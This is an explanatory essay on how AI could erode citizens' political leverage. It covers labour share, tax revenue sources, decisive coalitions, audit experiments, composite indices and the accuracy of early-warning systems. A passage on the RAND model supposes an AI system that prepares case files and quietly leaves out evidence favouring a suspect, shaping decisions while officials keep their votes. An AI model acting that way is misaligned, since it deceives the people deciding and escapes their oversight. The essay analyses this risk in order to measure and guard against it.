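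Boix's argument holds only if the shock is not too sudden or too large and politicians answer to the public rather than to AI's owners. In the twentieth century, businesses gained from public spending on health and education because they needed capable workers. AI companies that hire only a small part of the workforce may oppose such spending, and they will have plenty of money to fight it. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. The economist Paul Krugman argues that the strongly progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy of the postwar decades would probably have contained AI's harm, but that AI has arrived in a far more oligarchic United States.

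AI might also help voters hold politicians to account. Page suggests that people could use it to check a politician's claims against the evidence and earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. In an experiment with about 3,000 people, those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. However, they gained about as much as people do from ordinary internet searches, and those have been available for decades without making politicians noticeably more honest.

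Automated monitoring of officials may help more than better-informed voters would. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, software that searches members of parliament's expense claims for suspicious items and publishes what it finds. Few citizens would have read those receipts themselves. But publicity works only if voters, courts or prosecutors can punish the wrongdoing it reveals, so such tools strengthen elections but cannot replace them. Page adds that AI would have to serve each user's interests, and that companies would have to have little central control over what it tells people. That would be hard to guarantee if a few companies supplied both the AI that citizens used and much of the government's revenue.

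## Indicators that could show early erosion

People could respond to a loss of influence in time only if someone was measuring it. Some indicators, such as the labour share, show when people's leverage is falling. Others, such as how often popular policies become law, show when institutions are becoming less responsive. A few show whether people could still reverse their losses, for example by voting a government out.

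The table lists nine of the most useful indicators. The thresholds in the last column are rough judgements, because no country has yet stopped needing most of its people.

| Indicator | How often it appears | Latest value | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour share | Quarterly | 52.8% (April–June 2026) | A fall of more than a point a year for five years |
| Share of US federal revenue withheld from pay | Monthly | 67% (October 2025–April 2026) | Below 50% outside a recession |
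| Tax paid by the ten largest companies | Yearly in Ireland, rarely elsewhere | Over half of Irish corporation tax in recent years | Ten AI firms paying a quarter of all tax |
| Union contracts that limit automation | When contracts expire | No regular figure | Unions repeatedly failing to renew limits they had won |
| Size of the armed forces | Monthly in the US | About 1.3 million on active duty | Deep cuts while military strength grows |
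| Adoption of popular policies compared with unpopular ones | Occasional academic studies | None for 2026 | The gap halving |
| Officials' replies to test letters | One-off experiments | None for 2026 | A growing gap between useful and "useless" petitioners |
| Spending on schooling and health | Monthly for US federal health, yearly for schools | Health took 29% of US federal spending (October 2025–July 2026) | Spending per pupil falling for years in a growing economy |
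| Governments that lose elections and leave | After each election | No single figure | One refusal in an established democracy |

### Work and pay

The US labour share is at its lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this may be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees receive less than half.

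The fall has also sped up. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That implies an average fall of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year since then. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 1.6%, or about 0.9 points, lower than a year earlier.

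One bad year is not strong evidence, partly because the figures change after publication. The bureau first estimated the share at 54.1% for early 2026 (Hiring Lab, 2026), then lowered the estimate to 53.7%. The share has also mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so it has only just left that range.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in workers' share of income. Scheid (2026) attributes the fall at least partly to companies' adoption of AI. But the economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), says the recent productivity gains predate AI. Weaker unions and globalization had already been lowering the share for decades. If AI is now the main cause, the share should fall fastest in the industries that use AI most, so comparing industries would be a better test than looking at the national figure.

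The labour share could also hide a loss of leverage. It counts the pay of executives and AI engineers, some of whom earn millions of dollars a year, so it could hold steady while most workers' pay fell behind. The share of national income that goes to the lower-paid 90% of workers would be more informative.

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital. This is difficult because AI has no income of its own. Suppose a law firm earns 100, pays 70 in wages and keeps 30 as profit. It then replaces half its staff with an AI system that costs 10, so it pays 35 in wages and keeps 55. AI's share is 10% if we count what the AI company charges, but 35% if we count the wages it replaced. If competition cuts the price to 1, the first figure drops to 1% even though the AI does the same work. A measure based on prices could therefore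 stay close to zero while AI replaced most workers.

Kulveit and colleagues propose another economic measure, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A company could report a low figure by having a manager approve every recommendation without reading it. They also suggest tracking how complex legislation is, to show whether people can still understand it, but most people found tax codes hard to understand long before AI. They acknowledge that such measures lack external reference points, and they don't specify how much change would be dangerous.

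Strikes show workers' leverage more directly, but the official US count of major strikes does not record who won. A better indicator is whether workers can renew contracts that limit automation. American dockworkers' current contract runs until 2030. If they then lost their protection against automated equipment despite a long strike, that would suggest ports needed them less. It would not suggest this if they traded the protection for a large pay rise.

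### Where governments get their money

Individual income and payroll taxes supplied 87% of US federal revenue from October 2025 to July 2026, going by the figures in the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). This figure overstates how much the government relies on people's work, because individual income tax also covers profits from selling shares. If AI made shareholders much richer, the extra income tax they paid could keep the figure high even as wages shrank.

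Tax that employers withhold from pay is a better guide. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that this tax grew by 3% over the first seven months of the budget year, while other income and payroll taxes grew by 11%. Its share of all revenue fell from 69.3% to 67.1%, which looks like a small step towards a government that needs workers less.

It was a false alarm caused by higher tariffs, which more than tripled customs duties over the same period, from $59 billion to $190 billion. Excluding these duties, the share of revenue withheld from pay rose slightly, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The government also still relied on households for revenue from tariffs, because they bear much of the cost through higher prices. By July, refunds had reduced the year's customs revenue to $154 billion.

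In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when governments' sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo than those of the average OECD country. Saudi Arabia, for example, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

By this test, many governments already look suspicious for reasons unrelated to AI. The halfway point between the OECD average of about 12% from corporate tax and Norway's 30% from oil is 21%. Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century* (2025) reports that companies already pay that share of tax revenue on average in Africa and in Asia and the Pacific. In 26 countries, companies paid more than a quarter of all tax. A rapid rise that came mainly from AI companies would therefore be a stronger sign of erosion than a high level.

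The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that US corporate tax revenue fell by 24% in the first nine months of the budget year, even though profits were reaching records. A likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct many investments from their taxable profits immediately. Companies that build data centres have a lot to deduct, so an AI boom can reduce corporate tax revenue before increasing it.

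Other rich countries also show no shift away from taxing work. Across the OECD, taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the highest share since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). American workers may be losing leverage over employers, but there is little sign yet that governments need their taxes any less.

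These international figures appear late. A 2026 OECD report used 2023 data on the mix of taxes in Australia, Japan and Poland. The figures also fluctuate. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* shows that Norway's corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2% of national output in a single year. One year's change is therefore an unreliable warning sign in countries that rely on a volatile industry.

The number of companies paying tax also matters. Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, which supplies over a quarter of the country's tax revenue, so they pay at least an eighth of all tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. The Irish government fought the order in court for years, partly to protect its appeal to foreign companies, and lost in 2024. The case shows how a government can come to put a few large taxpayers' interests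 ahead of its own budget. But concentration alone doesn't show that a government has stopped serving its people, since Ireland remains a healthy democracy with good public services.

### Who could refuse an order

Soldiers and officials are easy to count, but changes in their numbers are easy to misread. The US federal civilian workforce shrank by around a tenth in 2025, mainly because the Trump administration wanted a smaller government, not because AI had taken over the work. An army could also keep all its soldiers while autonomous weapons took over the tasks that matter in a coup.

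A better measure would be how many people have to cooperate before an order takes effect. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, offers a way to calculate this using *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would take away that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

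Suppose a majority of five officials must approve any warrantless search of a home. Any three can approve one, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The government then gives two of the seats to copies of the same AI model, which always vote alike. Only four minimal coalitions remain: the three remaining officials, or the two AI seats with any one official. A ruler who controlled the AI would need to win over one person instead of three, even though people still held most of the seats.

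Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI can gain influence by choosing which options reach the people who decide. Counting votes would miss this influence. In the example, an AI system that prepared the files could leave out evidence in a suspect's favour while all five officials kept their votes.

Their model has an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. This is a useful marker, but an absolute monarchy would also fit it, even with no AI involved. The measures work best where written rules specify who decides. The South Korean soldiers who hesitated in 2024 had no formal vote on martial law, so a count based on the rules would have left them out. The measures also wouldn't show whether officials paid attention to anyone else, so a government of a thousand human officials could score well while ignoring millions of citizens.

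### Why evidence of lost responsiveness comes late

Researchers can't measure whether policy follows public opinion until the government has had time to act. Gilens and Page allowed four years for each proposal, so a similar study of 2026 proposals would have to wait until 2030.

Researchers would also need many proposals to tell a real decline from chance. Suppose a government adopts 40% of popular proposals and 20% of unpopular ones, and this 20-point gap then halves. With about 80 proposals a year, as Gilens and Page had, researchers would need about eight years of data from before the change and eight from after it to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the change came at the start of 2027, they would have to wait until about 2038.

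Governments are also slow to change. Laws stay in force until someone repeals them, and politicians who began their careers when workers were powerful may keep their habits for decades. Under the threshold version of the link, no decline would be measurable until leverage had fallen a long way.

Measures of leverage give an earlier warning because they record the supposed cause, and many are available within weeks or months. But they can't show that the effect will follow. Union membership in rich countries roughly halved after 1985, yet none of those countries has taken the vote away from workers.

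Researchers could detect erosion sooner by studying the groups that lose leverage first. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have already lost jobs relative to other young workers. If leverage matters, officials should become less helpful to people like them before they become less helpful to everyone else. Researchers could test this with yearly audit experiments that send officials requests and vary the writer's economic importance, although a single round would provide little evidence of a trend.

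Reply rates may soon become misleading, because an office that uses AI to answer letters could reply to everyone within a minute without helping any of them. Researchers would have to record whether each person received the benefit or repair they requested, which is slower and more expensive than counting replies.

Spending is easier to follow. If the leverage argument is right, governments will probably cut school funding before pensions, because they fund schools partly to gain productive workers. A long fall in spending per pupil while spending per pensioner held steady would be a worrying sign. It would be less worrying if AI tutors had made good teaching cheaper, so researchers should also check what children learn. Health spending is a weaker sign, since it rises as the population ages.

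The *Democratic Tendency Index (DTI)* (2025) would divide public spending on education by spending on internal security, and treat a fall in the ratio as an early sign of democratic decline. The paper leaves testing for later work. AI could make the ratio rise even as surveillance increases. If a government spends 5% of national output on education and 1.5% on policing, the ratio is 3.3. If AI lets it watch people more closely at half the cost, the ratio doubles to 6.7, and the country appears to have become more democratic. High education spending isn't always a good sign either, since many of the rulers Paglayan studied built schools to teach obedience.

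### Whether people could undo the damage

A country can recover from bad government if voters can still remove it. In 2023, Polish voters ended eight years of rule by a party that had brought much of the court system under its control. The new government then struggled to restore the courts' independence, partly because the president could veto its laws. A government's election defeat is therefore good evidence that citizens still have power, but not that they can quickly undo all the damage.

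Long tenure is harder to interpret. A government may stay in office for twenty years because it controls the media or because people like it. A refusal to leave after losing an election is much clearer evidence of erosion, but it comes very late for a warning.

A government that wanted to take decisions back from AI would need people who knew how to do the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For instance, a tax office could process a sample of returns without AI for a week and publish how many it completed correctly.

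A good result in such a drill could be misleading if it relied on staff who learned the job before AI arrived. They will eventually retire, and employers in occupations exposed to AI have been hiring fewer of the young people who might replace them. The number of trainees is therefore at least as important as the drill's result.

### Combining indicators into one score

A pilot index combines 117 indicators to score 27 countries on their exposure to AI worsening democratic decline. It covers economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarization. Denmark is the least exposed, with a score of 86.2, and China is the most exposed, with 28.6.

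New Zealand ranks 10th if the index uses the ordinary average of the five scores, but 19th if it uses the *geometric mean*, the fifth root of their product. One weak area lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. A country that scores 90 in four areas and 30 in the fifth has an ordinary average of 78, ahead of a country that scores 75 in all five. Its geometric mean is only about 72, which puts it behind.

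The choice of average depends on whether a country's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Here that means whether good courts and fair elections would protect people whose work nobody needed, which is the main point in dispute. Researchers can build an index on either assumption, so the index can't be used to test which is right.

The ten safest countries are all liberal democracies, which is unsurprising because 88 of the indicators measure the general health of democracy and only 29 concern AI. A country could therefore keep a high score for years while the source of its tax revenue shifted from workers to AI companies. The individual indicators would show this shift sooner than the combined score.

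### How often an alarm would be right

Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues built a monthly warning system for more than 170 countries, described in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*. It compares the meaning of newspaper headlines with examples describing a coup, an attempt to get around term limits or an attack on the courts, then estimates the risk of such an event over the next twelve months. They trained the part that detects current events on news from 1989 to 2014 and tested it on later news, where it did better than keyword searches.

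The system distinguishes fairly well between periods of high and low risk, according to Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*. That can still leave most alarms wrong, because serious erosion is rare. Suppose it happens in 3% of country-years (one country observed for one year), and that a signal catches 80% of these cases but also goes off in 10% of the others. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

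| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| No erosion | 97 | 873 | 970 |

Only 24 of the 121 alarms are correct, so a government or campaign group that treated every alarm as proof would be wrong about 80% of the time. The signal is still useful, since an alarm raises the estimated risk from 3% to 20% and its absence lowers the risk to 0.7%.

Waiting for a second, equally accurate signal helps if the two signals' errors are unrelated. When both went off, they would be right about two-thirds of the time, although together they would catch only 64% of real cases. If recessions tended to trigger both signals, so that the second went off in half of the first one's false alarms, they would be right only 28% of the time when both went off. Corporate tax revenue is therefore a poor signal to pair with the labour share, since both move with the business cycle, and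 an audit experiment would be a better choice.

The 3% is also a guess, because the future may not resemble the past. If AI raised the true rate of erosion to 10%, 47% of the same signal's warnings would be correct. The signal might also catch a smaller share of cases, because a system trained on coups and attacks on courts could miss a government that held elections on time but let its schools decay. Newspapers may not treat such a slow decline as news, and in countries without a free press they may not report it at all.

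How accurate a warning needs to be depends on what people would do in response. A one-in-five chance of serious erosion is enough to justify repeating an audit experiment or making companies disclose the tax they pay, but it would be a weak basis for banning a technology that might also pay for better hospitals.
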